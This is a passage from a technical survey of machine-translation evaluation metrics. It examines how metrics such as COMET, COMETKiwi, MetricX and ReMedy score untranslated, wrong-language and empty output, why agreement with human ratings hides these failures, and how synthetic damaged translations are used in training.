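In 2022, the 16 reference-based metrics ranked 82% of the untranslated pairs correctly on average. The eight reference-free metrics averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The original paper gives scores of −0.462 for UniTE-src and −0.246 for Cross-QE, which differ from the later figures in the table, but both metrics ranked fewer than 50% of the pairs correctly in either version.

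The best result of 2022 came from chrF, an old formula that counts the character sequences a candidate shares with the reference. It doesn't account for meaning, and it does very badly on some other kinds of error. BLEU, which counts shared whole words, reached only 68%. The synonym test probably explains most of this gap. "Amateur-Synchron-Schauspielern" shares no whole word with the reference's "Amateursynchronsprecher", but it shares the characters of "synchron".

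Moghe and colleagues also plot the results for whole copied sentences separately. Most reference-based metrics nearly always scored the translation above the copy. Several reference-free metrics almost always did the opposite, as expected from their formulas, but two others, COMETKiwi and MS-COMET-QE-22, did well.

COMETKiwi seems able to detect an untranslated sentence but not an untranslated word, which would explain its 62% for the category. Its scores on the three tests average 0.230, so they sum to 0.69. If it scored 0.7 on copied sentences, its average on the two word-level tests was about zero, the level of guessing. If it scored higher on copies, its word-level average was negative.

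Moghe and colleagues suggest that the two exceptions may have learned to represent languages differently. Training data is a related explanation, and some comparisons support it. Cross-QE and MS-COMET-QE-22 both build on COMET's design, but Microsoft trained MS-COMET-QE-22 on a several times larger set of human judgments, in 113 languages. UniTE-src and COMETKiwi both read the source and the candidate together, yet one ranks 19% of the pairs correctly and the other 62%, so design alone evidently does not explain the results. However, these metrics also differ in other ways, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the data.

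Cometoid22's developers trained it to reproduce, without a reference, the scores that COMET-22 gives with one. They submitted three versions in 2023, each trained on more data than the one before. COMET-22 ranked 86% of the untranslated pairs correctly that year, but the Cometoid22 versions ranked only 44% to 48% correctly. A metric can apparently learn to reproduce another metric's scores on ordinary translations without learning its low scores for untranslated text, presumably because the training examples contain little such text.

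The do-not-translate results help explain the worst scores. UniTE-src ranks 93% of those pairs correctly and XLsimQE 97%, but both fail on most of the untranslated pairs. The simplest explanation is that source words in the candidate raise the score, whether or not they belong there. UniTE-src was also the best of the 24 metrics in 2022 at detecting omissions, with 97% correct, but a copy of the source has no omissions to detect.

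Metrics that mark errors within the text have the same problem. Moghe and colleagues tested xCOMET's markings by counting a translation as better if it had fewer or less severe marked errors. For the XL version of the metric, the markings ranked 42% of the untranslated pairs correctly, compared with 61% for its ordinary score. The counting method may explain part of this result, because a fully copied sentence can count as one long error while a decent translation may contain two short ones.

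### Winning a pair and winning it clearly

The share correct shows how often a metric gets the order right, but not by how much. Moghe and colleagues therefore also measure the difference between the two scores. Since metrics use different scales, they first convert every score:

score* = (score − mean) / IQR

The mean and the interquartile range (IQR, the width of the middle half of the scores) are computed from the metric's scores for that year's WMT translations. The margin, called sensitivity, is the average of score*(good) − score*(incorrect). A margin of 1 means that good translations score, on average, one IQR higher than incorrect ones.

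The two measures can disagree. If a metric wins three pairs by 0.1 each and loses a fourth by 1.0, it ranks 75% of the pairs correctly, but its average margin is −0.175. Some reference-free metrics show large differences of this kind on untranslated text:

| Metric | Share correct | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE (2022) | 57% | −0.126 |
| MetricX-23-QE (2023) | 69% | 0.100 |
| CometKiwi-XL (2023) | 62% | 2.047 |
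| GEMBA-MQM (2023) | 55% | 2.380 |

COMET-QE scores the translated candidate above the untranslated one in more than half the pairs, but the untranslated candidates have the higher average score. This fits He and colleagues' finding that COMET-QE gave copies of the source a slightly higher average score than human translations.

MetricX-23-QE ranks more pairs correctly than CometKiwi-XL, but its margin is only about a twentieth as large. MetricX-23-QE is therefore better for choosing between two candidate translations, where only the order matters, while CometKiwi-XL is better for comparing systems by their average scores, where the size of the margin matters. If a system left a tenth of its output untranslated, in the same mixture of whole sentences and single words as in ACES, its average would fall by about 0.2 interquartile ranges under CometKiwi-XL but by only 0.01 under MetricX-23-QE,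 too little to notice.

GEMBA-MQM asks GPT-4 to mark errors and computes a score from them. Its large margin and the low share of pairs it ranks correctly suggest many ties. If GPT-4 finds the same errors in both translations, or none, the scores are equal and the pair counts as a failure. When the scores did differ, the untranslated candidate must usually have scored far below the other.

### Why the results for 2022 and 2023 do not line up

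Moghe and colleagues warn against comparing the two years directly, because even unchanged metrics gave different results in 2023 for 2,659 examples, about 7% of the set. They suspect the organisers of the two competitions processed double quotation marks differently.

COMETKiwi's score on untranslated sentences fell from 0.230 in 2022 to −0.105 in 2023, or from 62% correct to 45%. Quotation marks are unlikely to explain the whole drop. They affected 113 of the 1,300 examples, and Moghe and colleagues left those out when they calculated the margins, but COMETKiwi's average margin on the remaining 1,187 still fell from 0.699 to −0.180. The conversion to a common scale divides by a positive number, which cannot change a margin's sign, so COMETKiwi must have given different scores to the same sentences in the two years.

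The 2022 entry combined several models, whereas the 2023 organisers probably used a simpler public version as their baseline, which would explain the lower figure. If so, the lower figure is more relevant to most users, because they can easily run the public version. For comparison, MS-COMET-QE-22 was unchanged, and its margin moved only from 2.564 to 2.730. Its margins in other categories grew by about the same proportion, as expected if only the scale had changed.

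Newer or larger metrics did not always score better on untranslated text. Moghe and colleagues compared successive metrics from the same teams on the 33,817 examples without the quotation-mark problem. CometKiwi-XL scored the same as the 2022 COMETKiwi entry, and the larger CometKiwi-XXL gained 0.142. KG-BERTScore gained 0.266 after its developers replaced its BERTScore component with COMET-QE, but still ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. The three versions of xCOMET scored 0.181 to 0.362 lower than their predecessor, COMET-22.

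### How the total score hides the failure

ACES also combines the ten category scores into a single weighted total, the ACES-Score. Addition, omission, mistranslation, overtranslation (too specific a word) and undertranslation (too general a word) each have a weight of 5. Untranslated text, text that should stay untranslated, wrong language and real-world knowledge each have a weight of 1, and punctuation has a weight of 0.1. The total ranges from −29.1 to 29.1.

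With these weights, the difference between failing every untranslated pair and passing them all is only 2 points, compared with 10 for omission. KG-BERTScore came first in 2022 with 17.5 points although it ranked only 27% of the untranslated pairs correctly, which lowered its score by less than half a point. If untranslated text had counted as much as omission, KG-BERTScore would have dropped to eighth among the 24 metrics. In 2023 it led again with 18.0 points, just ahead of COMETKiwi with 17.9, and both had negative scores on untranslated text.

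Moghe and colleagues deliberately gave untranslated and wrong-language text a low weight. They treat these as minor errors because both automatic language detection and a person correcting the translation afterwards can find them easily. They also advise against drawing conclusions from the total alone.

The reasoning is sound for whole copied sentences, which a language detector should usually catch, but much less convincing for the two word-level tests. A detector would presumably label the sentence with "Amateur-Doubling-Schauspielern" as German, because nearly all of it is German and "Doubling" isn't the French word. A human editor would probably notice the error, but when a program uses the metric to choose among candidates, the user may be the first person to read the sentence.

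### Wrong-language and empty candidates

ACES has 2,000 examples in which the incorrect translation is in a language related to the right one. The language pairs are Spanish and Catalan, Hindi and Marathi, and Czech and Polish, and each language is the right one in some examples and the wrong one in others. A machine produced the good translation, and a human produced the incorrect one.

With pairs built this way, a low score means something different for reference-free metrics that do not receive the target language, because a human translation into Catalan may well be better than a machine translation into Spanish. The ACES team expected these metrics to score the human translation higher. MetricX-23-QE ranked only 15% of the pairs correctly, but this may simply mean that it recognizes accurate translations well. The result confirms that the metric should not be used alone where the output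 language is in doubt, but it is only weak evidence of how well the metric compares meanings.

Reference-based metrics should do better, since the reference is in the right language. Even so, COMET-22 ranked only 34% of the pairs correctly in 2022, against 85% for chrF. Moghe and colleagues suggest that the machine translation may have lost some of the meaning, so that a faithful human translation in a neighbouring language ends up closer to the reference in the encoder's vector space.

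Two MetricX models from 2022 fit this explanation. They had the same base model and size, but the developers trained one on DA ratings only and the other on both DA and MQM ratings. The DA-only model ranked 76% of the wrong-language pairs correctly, while the model trained on both ranked 44% correctly. A pair of larger models showed a similar drop, from 63% to 34%. Training on MQM ratings may make a metric deduct more for flaws in the machine translation. If the metric does not also learn to deduct for the wrong language, it will score the flawless Catalan sentence higher than the translation.

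ACES only shows which candidate scores higher, while *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* reports the scores themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers took one WMT 2023 system's translations of the same English sentences into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. They swapped the translations between languages and scored them with the 2022 version of COMET, which uses a reference. For comparison, they scored empty lines and fluent but unrelated sentences in the right language.

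| Candidate | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in the right language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Translation in Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation in Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Translation in Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentence in the right language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

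A system that produced Russian whenever it was asked for Ukrainian would lose only 0.025 COMET points, or 7% of the distance between a real translation and an unrelated sentence. If it produced Chinese instead, it would lose 81% of that distance. The small penalty for related languages matters because Kanojia and colleagues found that when current systems write in the wrong language, they often choose a related language that is better supported. COMET would probably penalize Russian in place of Belarusian about as lightly, although the experiment did not include Belarusian.

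COMET and COMETKiwi also over-score empty translations, which should receive 0 under the DA rating guidelines because they convey none of the meaning. Across four language directions, average scores for empty lines ranged from 0.335 to 0.392 for COMET with a reference, and from 0.315 to 0.537 for COMETKiwi. For German–English, COMETKiwi scored empty lines higher than unrelated English sentences, which averaged 0.447, and it scored 8 of 550 real translations below an empty line. In the other directions, fewer than 0.4% of real translations scored below an empty line.

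The scores of empty candidates also varied with the source, although an empty line is equally bad for every source. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* attributes this to training. COMET's training data probably contained no empty candidates rated 0, but COMET learned from it that some source sentences tend to receive worse translations than others. This expectation still influences the score when the candidate is empty. The paper recommends setting the scores of empty candidates to 0 before averaging, and doing the same for output that a language detector identifies as being in the wrong language.

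### Language models as judges

The language-model results in ACES date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. GEMBA-DA, which prompted a GPT model for a score from 0 to 100, ranked 33% of the untranslated pairs correctly with a reference and 20% without one. Two small open models, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and a version of Flan-T5 with 3 billion, ranked between 17% and 24% of them correctly.

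These figures look worse than those of most trained metrics, but an unknown share of the pairs counted as wrong were ties. GEMBA-DA used only seven different scores across ACES. When one of the open models failed to produce a number, Moghe and colleagues recorded a score of 0, so two such failures in a pair made a tie. A model that was correct on 20% of pairs may therefore have tied on some of the other 80% rather than scored the untranslated candidate higher.

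Asking the model to choose between two candidates would avoid most ties. Moghe and colleagues tried this, but the models usually named an option and then repeated both translations, so it was unclear whether the choice reflected any judgment. Current models follow such instructions easily, and the prompt can name the target language. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to how judges such as Gemini 3 Flash would perform, and GEMBA-DA's low scores are better evidence against coarse scoring scales than against language models in general.

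### A newer trained metric with and without references

Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, trained a metric on human preferences between translations instead of individual ratings. They started from Gemma 2, a Google language model, and replaced the part that predicts words with one that outputs a single score r. For each pair of translations of the same source, training reduces this loss:

L = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse) − m)

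Here m is the difference between the two human ratings, and σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better translation's score rises relative to the worse one's, and a larger difference in ratings requires a larger gap in scores. A second term keeps the scores roughly between −3 and 3. Although training uses pairs, the trained metric scores one translation at a time.

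The same ReMedy model works with or without a reference, so any difference between the two modes must come from the reference itself. Most comparisons in ACES, by contrast, involve different models.

| Model | Reference | Untranslated (τ) | Share correct | Wrong language (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMedy, 2 billion parameters | yes | 0.63 | 82% | 0.20 |
| ReMedy, 2 billion parameters | no | 0.11 | 56% | −0.17 |
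| ReMedy, 9 billion parameters | yes | 0.70 | 85% | 0.31 |
| ReMedy, 9 billion parameters | no | 0.39 | 70% | 0.04 |

Without the reference, the smaller model drops 26 percentage points on untranslated text and the larger one drops about 15. The larger model's τ falls only from 0.86 to 0.81 on omission, and it rises slightly on mistranslation, from 0.71 to 0.73. The reference therefore helps far more in detecting untranslated text than in detecting these more ordinary errors.

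The larger model had the highest ACES-Score of all the metrics that Tan and Monz compared, at 19.90 with a reference. Better training on human preferences and a much larger model had improved the overall result, but on untranslated text it scored 0.39 without a reference, the same as MS-COMET-QE-22, the best reference-free metric of 2022 on this error. Tan and Monz used no artificial examples of bad translations. They note that all the neural metrics they compared do poorly on wrong-language text, and they suggest synthetic training data as a promising remedy.

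## Why agreement with human ratings can hide the failure

WMT ranks metrics mainly by how closely their scores match human ratings of real translations. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) ranked UniTE-src ninth of 20 metrics and chrF sixteenth. Yet chrF was that year's best metric on the untranslated pairs in ACES, and UniTE-src was one of the worst. MS-COMET-QE-22, the best reference-free metric on those pairs, came fifteenth in the WMT ranking. A metric can therefore agree well with human ratings and still fail on untranslated text. This is partly because of how people rate such text, but probably more because it rarely occurs among the translations they rate.

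### How people rate untranslated text

In direct assessment (DA), a copy of the source should score near 0, but no rule sets how many points to deduct for a single untranslated word. Freitag and colleagues used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) instead because DA had become unreliable for good output. DA raters had even scored human translations below machine translations.

In the version of MQM that Google uses for WMT, the penalty depends on an error's category and severity:

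| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

Raters mark at most five errors per segment (usually a sentence), so the total penalty cannot exceed 25 points. Untranslated text is one of the ordinary error categories. "The cat is on the tapis" would normally receive a 5-point penalty, the same as "The cat is on the bed", because each has one error that changes or hides the meaning.

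The definition of Non-translation alone does not settle how to label a full copy. The label is for segments "too badly garbled to permit reliable identification of individual errors". A copied French sentence is not garbled, so a rater could instead mark it as one long untranslated span, with a penalty of only 5. The copy would then score the same as "The cat is on the bed" and better than any translation with two major errors. MQM ratings may therefore themselves be too lenient toward some copies.

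WMT has since moved most languages to a third scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA). *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 of the 16 language pairs used it in 2025. Raters mark errors without naming a category, then set a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect"). A rater can give a copy 0 without choosing a label, but no one can tell from the data which errors were untranslated words.

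### From ratings to correlations and pairs

The simplest way to compare a metric with human ratings is to correlate the two over all rated translations. Part of a high correlation can come from telling easy source sentences from hard ones, which does not help a user choose between two translations of the same sentence. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, separated these two abilities using English–German data from WMT 2023. They calculated rank correlations with MQM scores over all translations, then within each group of translations of the same source, and finally within groups where no translation had a major error.

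| Metric | All together | Same source | Same source, all good |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.561 | 0.411 | 0.182 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.292 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |

The last three trained or prompted metrics in the table use no reference, yet they do about as well as COMET within a source, which suggests that dropping the reference does little harm. The ACES results for untranslated text suggest something very different, because they come from pairs that ordinary rated data seldom contain.

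Another approach is to turn ratings into pairs, each with a better and a worse translation of the same source. For several years, the WMT organisers made these pairs from DA ratings and left out any whose ratings were within 25 points of each other, since differences that small could be noise. They then calculated the tau-like score from the remaining pairs.

MQM ratings need a different treatment, because many good translations have exactly the same penalty. Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, WMT's current measure for segments, gives a metric credit for recognizing ties. If two scores differ by no more than a threshold, the measure treats them as equal. Each metric gets whichever threshold makes its accuracy highest:

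accuracy = (pairs ordered correctly + ties recognized) / all pairs

Suppose a metric gives these invented scores to four candidates, and its threshold is 0.03:

| Candidate | Human penalty | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| "The cat is on the carpet" | 0 | 0.90 |
| "The cat is on the rug" | 0 | 0.88 |
| "The cat is on the bed" | 5 | 0.75 |
| "Le chat est sur le tapis" | 25 | 0.92 |

The four candidates form six pairs. The metric correctly ties "carpet" and "rug" and places both above "bed", so it gets those three pairs right. It gets the three pairs that include the copy wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Misranking the copy against a perfect translation lowers the accuracy no more than it would if the two differed by 1 point instead of 25.

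### The arithmetic of rarity

If 1 in 1,000 pairs of candidates contains a copy, a metric that misranks every such pair loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy compared with one that ranks them all correctly. One copy among N candidates appears in 2/N of the pairs, so this rate corresponds to about 1 copied candidate in 2,000.

Tan and Monz's WMT 2022 results show how small this loss is. Among metrics with a reference, ReMedy scored 58.9%, MetricX-XXL 58.8% and a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM-2 58.0%. The loss from copies would be 0.1 points, which equals the gap between the first two metrics and is an eighth of the gap between the second and third. Among metrics without a reference, ReMedy scored 57.8%, another PaLM-2 model 57.5% and COMETKiwi 55.5%. ReMedy's lead over COMETKiwi is therefore 2.3 points. A metric with that lead could rank every copy wrongly and stay ahead until copies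 appeared in about 2.3% of the pairs, or more than 1 candidate in 100.

The older DA pairs are somewhat more sensitive to copies. A copy rated near 0 differs from a decent translation by far more than 25 points, so the threshold keeps that pair but removes many ordinary ones. If it removed 80% of the ordinary pairs, the share with a copy would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. The greatest possible loss would then rise to 0.5 percentage points, which would still be hard to notice without looking for it.

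Pearson correlation, which accounts for the size of differences, would change more. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings on ordinary translations, whose penalties average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 2. If 1 candidate in 1,000 is a copy with a penalty of 25, and the metric scores copies one standard deviation above its average, the correlation falls to about 0.46. That drop could change a metric's rank, but only if the raters used the 25-point label.

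### How often copies occur in rated data

No one seems to have published a count of copies or long untranslated passages in WMT's rated data, so the figure of 1 pair in 1,000 is an illustration, not an estimate. Juraska and colleagues come closest, writing that the data represent some types of bad translation "not sufficiently (or at all)", but they do not count them.

The ratings show that most of the translations are good. In the eight WMT datasets from 2022 and 2023 that Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues examined, between 19.1% and 63.2% of the translations had no errors, and more than half of each dataset had no major errors. The average penalties also limit how common non-translations could be. Online-G, a middling English–German system from 2022, had an average penalty of 1.22 points. Even if all its other sentences had been perfect, at most 4.9% (1.22/25) could have received the 25-point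 non-translation label. The true share must be much lower, since ordinary errors account for most of the penalty.

Agreement with human ratings also depends on which outputs people rate. In 2025, the organisers used automatic metrics to help select which systems' output to include, which probably excluded some of the worst. But they also had people rate only the half of the source texts that the systems translated most differently, which could make copies more common in the sample because a copy usually shares little text with the other candidates.

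In that year's segment results, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top places, ahead of the trained metrics, although these three reference-based metrics had no training on human ratings. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs further analysis. Wrong-language output may have contributed, since chrF and BERTScore do well on untranslated text and the test included less supported languages such as Bhojpuri. This is speculation, and other features of the new test, such as its longer texts, could also explain the result.

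### Comparing whole systems

At the system level, a metric's scores are averaged over a test set, and pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the averages put in the same order as the human ratings. This measure alone made up a quarter of the 2022 ranking. WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy, which also compares how certain the two orderings are. For each pair of systems, the metric earns

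1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

where each p is the result of a significance test of whether the first system is better. If people clearly favour one system (p = 0.02) and the metric's scores leave the matter uncertain (p = 0.40), the metric earns 0.62 for that pair.

Copying can change such averages substantially. Online-B ranked third among the 14 machine systems for English–German in 2022, with an average penalty of 1.04. If it had copied 2% of its sentences and raters had labelled them non-translations, its penalty would have risen to 1.52 and it would have dropped to eleventh. A metric that scored the copies like ordinary translations would have kept it in third place and ordered 8 of the 91 system pairs wrongly, lowering the metric's pairwise accuracy by almost 9 percentage points. If raters had instead marked each copy as a single major error, Online-B would have dropped only to sixth.

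System-level accuracy can therefore expose the failure, but only if one of the systems copies noticeably more than the others. Few such systems enter competitions, and analysts may remove those that do. *Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC23)* (Lo, Larkin and Knowles, 2023) mentions a proposal to leave outlying systems out of Pearson correlations, because a single very bad system can make most metrics look accurate. Excluding outliers is reasonable for comparing good systems, but it would also discard the output most likely to show how a metric treats copies.

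### Adding worse translations

Lo and colleagues started the Metric Score Landscape Challenge because researchers validate metrics on strong WMT systems and then use them on much weaker ones. They trained their own translation systems for four language pairs and saved copies of the models at many points during training. The earliest copies produced nearly worthless output, with BLEU scores below 1, and the latest scored between 20 and 30.

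Several metrics gave odd results on this material. MaTESe, which marks errors, ranked some of the poor systems in reverse order. GEMBA-MQM gave nearly all of their output the lowest possible score, so it did not separate terrible systems from mediocre ones. Calibri-COMET22 gave one score to 210 English–German segments and another to 206, although other metrics scored the same segments very differently. This pattern was hardly visible in the WMT submissions alone. Lo and colleagues had no human ratings for the added output, so only gross misorderings count as clear errors.

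The problem persists in newer metrics. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) repeated the test with six Japanese–Chinese systems, and COMETKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT had difficulty ranking the worst of them. UvA-MT, which uses the average probability that Google's Gemma 3 model assigns to the candidate's tokens, scored a system with almost unreadable output about as high as the WMT submissions. Repetition may be the reason, because early models tend to repeat themselves and a language model usually assigns a phrase a higher probability once it has occurred, much as copying becomes more probable after a few copied words.

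Poor output of this kind is mostly nonsense and repetition, so it does not test copying directly. Knowles and colleagues came closer with 18 Japanese texts that were to be translated into Chinese. One candidate was entirely in English, and the other was a mixture of English and Chinese with the full meaning. (Neither contained the Japanese source, so these were wrong-language and mixed-language outputs, not copies.)

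| Metric | Mixed text scored higher | English scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 1 | 17 |
| UvA-MT | 1 | 17 |
| MetricX-25 | 2 | 16 |
| Polycand-2 | 17 | 1 |
| mr7.2.1 | 18 | 0 |

COMETKiwi, UvA-MT and MetricX-25 nearly always gave the higher score to the candidate with no Chinese in it. Polycand-2 and mr7.2.1 did the opposite, also without using a reference, so reference-free metrics can avoid this failure. Every reference-based baseline scored the candidate with some Chinese higher, as expected, because it shared Chinese words with the reference. Knowles and colleagues count MetricX-25 as an exception among reference-based metrics, but Lavie and colleagues list it, with a question mark, as reference-free. The comparison covers only eighteen texts, but the results for each metric are very consistent.

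Metrics can also give near-perfect scores to translations that contain errors. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues took translations to which a metric gave at least 99% of its maximum score and checked whether human raters had found them free of errors. Of the translations GEMBA-MQM scored this highly, only 52% in English–German and 37% in Chinese–English were error-free. MetricX-23-QE did better, at 66% and 55%, but it gave such scores to only 14% and 20% of the error-free translations. The study used WMT translations with ordinary errors, so it shows that metrics overestimate quality more widely but does not show how they score copies.

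Calculating accuracy separately at each level of quality can stop averages from hiding such problems. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) divides WMT translations into 250 equal-sized groups by MQM score. The lowest group contains the worst 0.4%, where copies with the 25-point label would be concentrated. A failure that lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points could be obvious there if the data contain any copies.

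### Where people may disagree

The right human rating is not always clear. In *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset of translations from English into nine languages, annotators check whether marked errors are genuine. The rules count words left in English as untranslated errors, even if the system changed the words, but exempt the names of people and places. This exemption makes sense for French or German, but less clearly for Chinese or Japanese, where translators usually write foreign names in the local script and a reader may well consider an English name untranslated.

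Loanwords raise a similar question, since a word such as "software" belongs to both English and German. MQM lets the rater ignore the word, make a neutral remark, or mark a minor or major error, so the penalty for the same word can range from 0 to 5 points. A metric trained on such ratings won't necessarily learn to treat every source word as an error, and it shouldn't, because some are also valid in the target language.

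Knowles and colleagues consider the proper score for mixed-language text an open question that depends on the audience. Someone who reads both English and Chinese could understand all of their mixed candidates, while someone who reads only Chinese would miss a good part. People might therefore reasonably prefer either the mixed text or the English text, depending on which languages they know. But a user who asked for Chinese would have little reason to prefer text with no Chinese in it.

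A rater must know two closely related languages well to notice that a sentence is in the wrong one, which makes the error even harder to spot than English in place of Chinese. The difference can be as small as a spelling convention. Knowles and colleagues scored 20 English sentences in both British and American spelling, with the target labelled as British English, American English or just English. The label did not change which version scored higher. Polycand-2 scored the American version higher in 16 cases, and COMETKiwi was evenly split.

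### Preferences instead of separate ratings

Human ratings are noisy even for ordinary errors. Tan and Monz cite rank correlations of only 0.2 to 0.45 between MQM raters, which is why they trained ReMedy on preferences. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested whether people judge more consistently when they see two translations side by side. Agreement between raters rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German and from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English, where 1 is perfect agreement.

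The larger gain was in marking the same error consistently across translations. For Chinese–English, raters marked the same span consistently 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68% when they saw two. A rater who marks the untranslated word "tapis" in one candidate should therefore be more likely to mark it in the other, but Song and colleagues did not test untranslated words separately. They also deliberately compared systems of similar quality, so their data are unlikely to contain many copies.

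WMT seems to have moved in the same direction. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page gives the findings of the 2026 translation task the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Better comparisons reduce noise, but they cannot provide examples of errors that the compared systems do not make. For example, ReMedy leads on ordinary rated data, but without a reference it only matched the best reference-free metric of 2022 on the untranslated pairs in ACES.

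*FiRE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, needs no training on ratings. It asks a general-purpose language model which of two translations is better in faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style, then combines the answers. The paper also introduces a set of human comparisons on the same three criteria, and reports closer agreement with people than metrics that predict scores or analyse errors. It examines the model's bias toward its own translations and toward one position in the prompt, but the abstract mentions no test on untranslated output. Such a test would be useful because a copied sentence keeps the source's meaning and style exactly and is fluent in its own language, so it could be preferred on all three criteria unless the prompt makes the target language part of the judgment.

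## Making bad translations on purpose: word dropping, masked-token replacement and back-translation

Human raters see few very bad translations, so metric developers make their own by damaging good translations with a program, then add them to the training data. These corrupted translations take almost no effort to make, and they need no human rating because the damaged version should score lower than the original. Three methods have become standard: deleting words, letting a language model replace words, and translating the sentence into another language and back.

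### Three kinds of damage

The table shows what each method might do to a good 13-word English translation of "Le chat noir dort sur le tapis du salon depuis ce matin". The sentences are invented, but the rates are those Moosa and colleagues used to train MT-Ranker.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The black cat has been sleeping on the living-room carpet since this morning. |
| Word dropping | The cat has been sleeping the living-room carpet since this morning. |
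| Masked-token replacement | The old cat has been sleeping on the living-room sofa since this morning. |
| Back-translation | The black cat has been asleep on the rug in the living room since this morning. |
| Back-translation, then replacement | The black dog has been asleep on the rug in the living room since this afternoon. |

Word dropping deletes a random 15% of the words, which here means two words. Losing "black" imitates an omission, and losing "on" breaks the grammar. Words are chosen regardless of their importance, so one run may remove the main verb and the next only an article.

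Masked-token replacement also picks 15% of the words, but hides them instead of deleting them. A masked language model, trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, then fills the gaps. Its predictions suit the English context, so the result usually reads well. But the model isn't given the French source, so it may insert "sofa" where "carpet" is correct, which imitates a fluent mistranslation.

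Back-translation uses translation models to turn the whole English sentence into French and then back into English. The result is usually a paraphrase, but sometimes it contains the kind of mistake real systems make. For example, "The black cat sleeps on the living-room rug since this morning" carries over the French use of the present tense.

In the last row, the program back-translates the sentence and then replaces 15% of the words in the paraphrase. The result differs from the original in wording as well as in meaning, so a metric cannot identify the two wrong words just by detecting what changed.

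### BLEURT's training on damaged sentences

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) made this kind of training well known with *BLEURT*. They had only a few thousand human ratings for some experiments, and they expected translation systems to improve, so a metric trained on old ratings would have to judge better translations than any it had seen. They therefore added a stage of training on synthetic pairs before the training on ratings.

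Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million English segments from Wikipedia and produced about 6.5 million damaged versions to train BLEURT. For masked-token replacement, they hid up to 15 tokens per sentence, either scattered or in a row. For back-translation, they used a model trained on English and German. They then dropped words from about 30% of the resulting sentences, choosing a random number of words up to the full length of the sentence. This removes about half the words in those sentences on average, far more than MT-Ranker's 15%, because they wanted BLEURT to cope with truncated and empty output.

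No one rated these pairs. Instead, BLEURT learned to predict nine automatic signals for each one:

- three scores of similarity between the two sentences, from BLEU, ROUGE (another measure of word overlap) and BERTScore;
- four estimates of how probable one sentence is as a back-translation of the other, through French or German and in either direction;
- a classifier's judgment of whether the original entails the damaged version, contradicts it or does neither;
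- a label for whether the change came from back-translation or from masking.

For an original z and a damaged version z̃, one of the back-translation signals is

log P(z̃ | z) / |z̃|

where |z̃| is the number of tokens in the damaged version. An exact calculation would add up the probabilities over every possible French translation of z, so Sellam and colleagues use only the most probable one. The training minimizes a weighted sum of the prediction errors for all nine signals:

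L = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ γₖ ℓₖ(m)

Here M is the number of pairs, ℓₖ(m) is the error in predicting signal k for pair m, and γₖ is that signal's weight.

The signals can disagree. In the table above, the version with "old" and "sofa" shares 11 of its 13 words with the original, while the back-translation shares only 10 of its 16. Word overlap therefore gives a higher score to the sentence with the wrong meaning, while an entailment classifier should give a higher score to the back-translation. This may explain the results of an ablation, in which BLEURT was trained on one signal alone or with one left out. BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation probabilities improved BLEURT's agreement with human ratings on the 2017 WMT data, but BLEU and ROUGE lowered it. Sellam and colleagues kept BLEU and ROUGE because they might help on other tasks.

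The synthetic stage helped most when ratings were scarce. The table gives the larger BLEURT model's rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven language pairs into English.

| Test year | Rated training examples | Without synthetic stage | With synthetic stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,360 | 59.8 | 62.5 |
| 2018 | 9,492 | 34.5 | 35.6 |
| 2019 | 147,691 | 33.2 | 33.8 |

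The ratings of 2018 and 2019 were also noisier, which may account for part of the smaller gain.

To imitate improving systems, Sellam and colleagues sorted the 2017 translations into ten groups by rating, from the worst (B = 1) to the best (B = 10). They kept a translation for training with probability 1/B^α and for testing with probability 1/(11 − B)^α. When the skew factor α is 0, every translation is kept. When it is 3, a translation from the best group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the training set, and the set shrinks to 11.9% of its original size. BLEURT trained without the synthetic stage fell below BERTScore at a skew of 1.0 and below BLEU at 1.5, but with that stage it stayed ahead of both until the skew reached 3.0.

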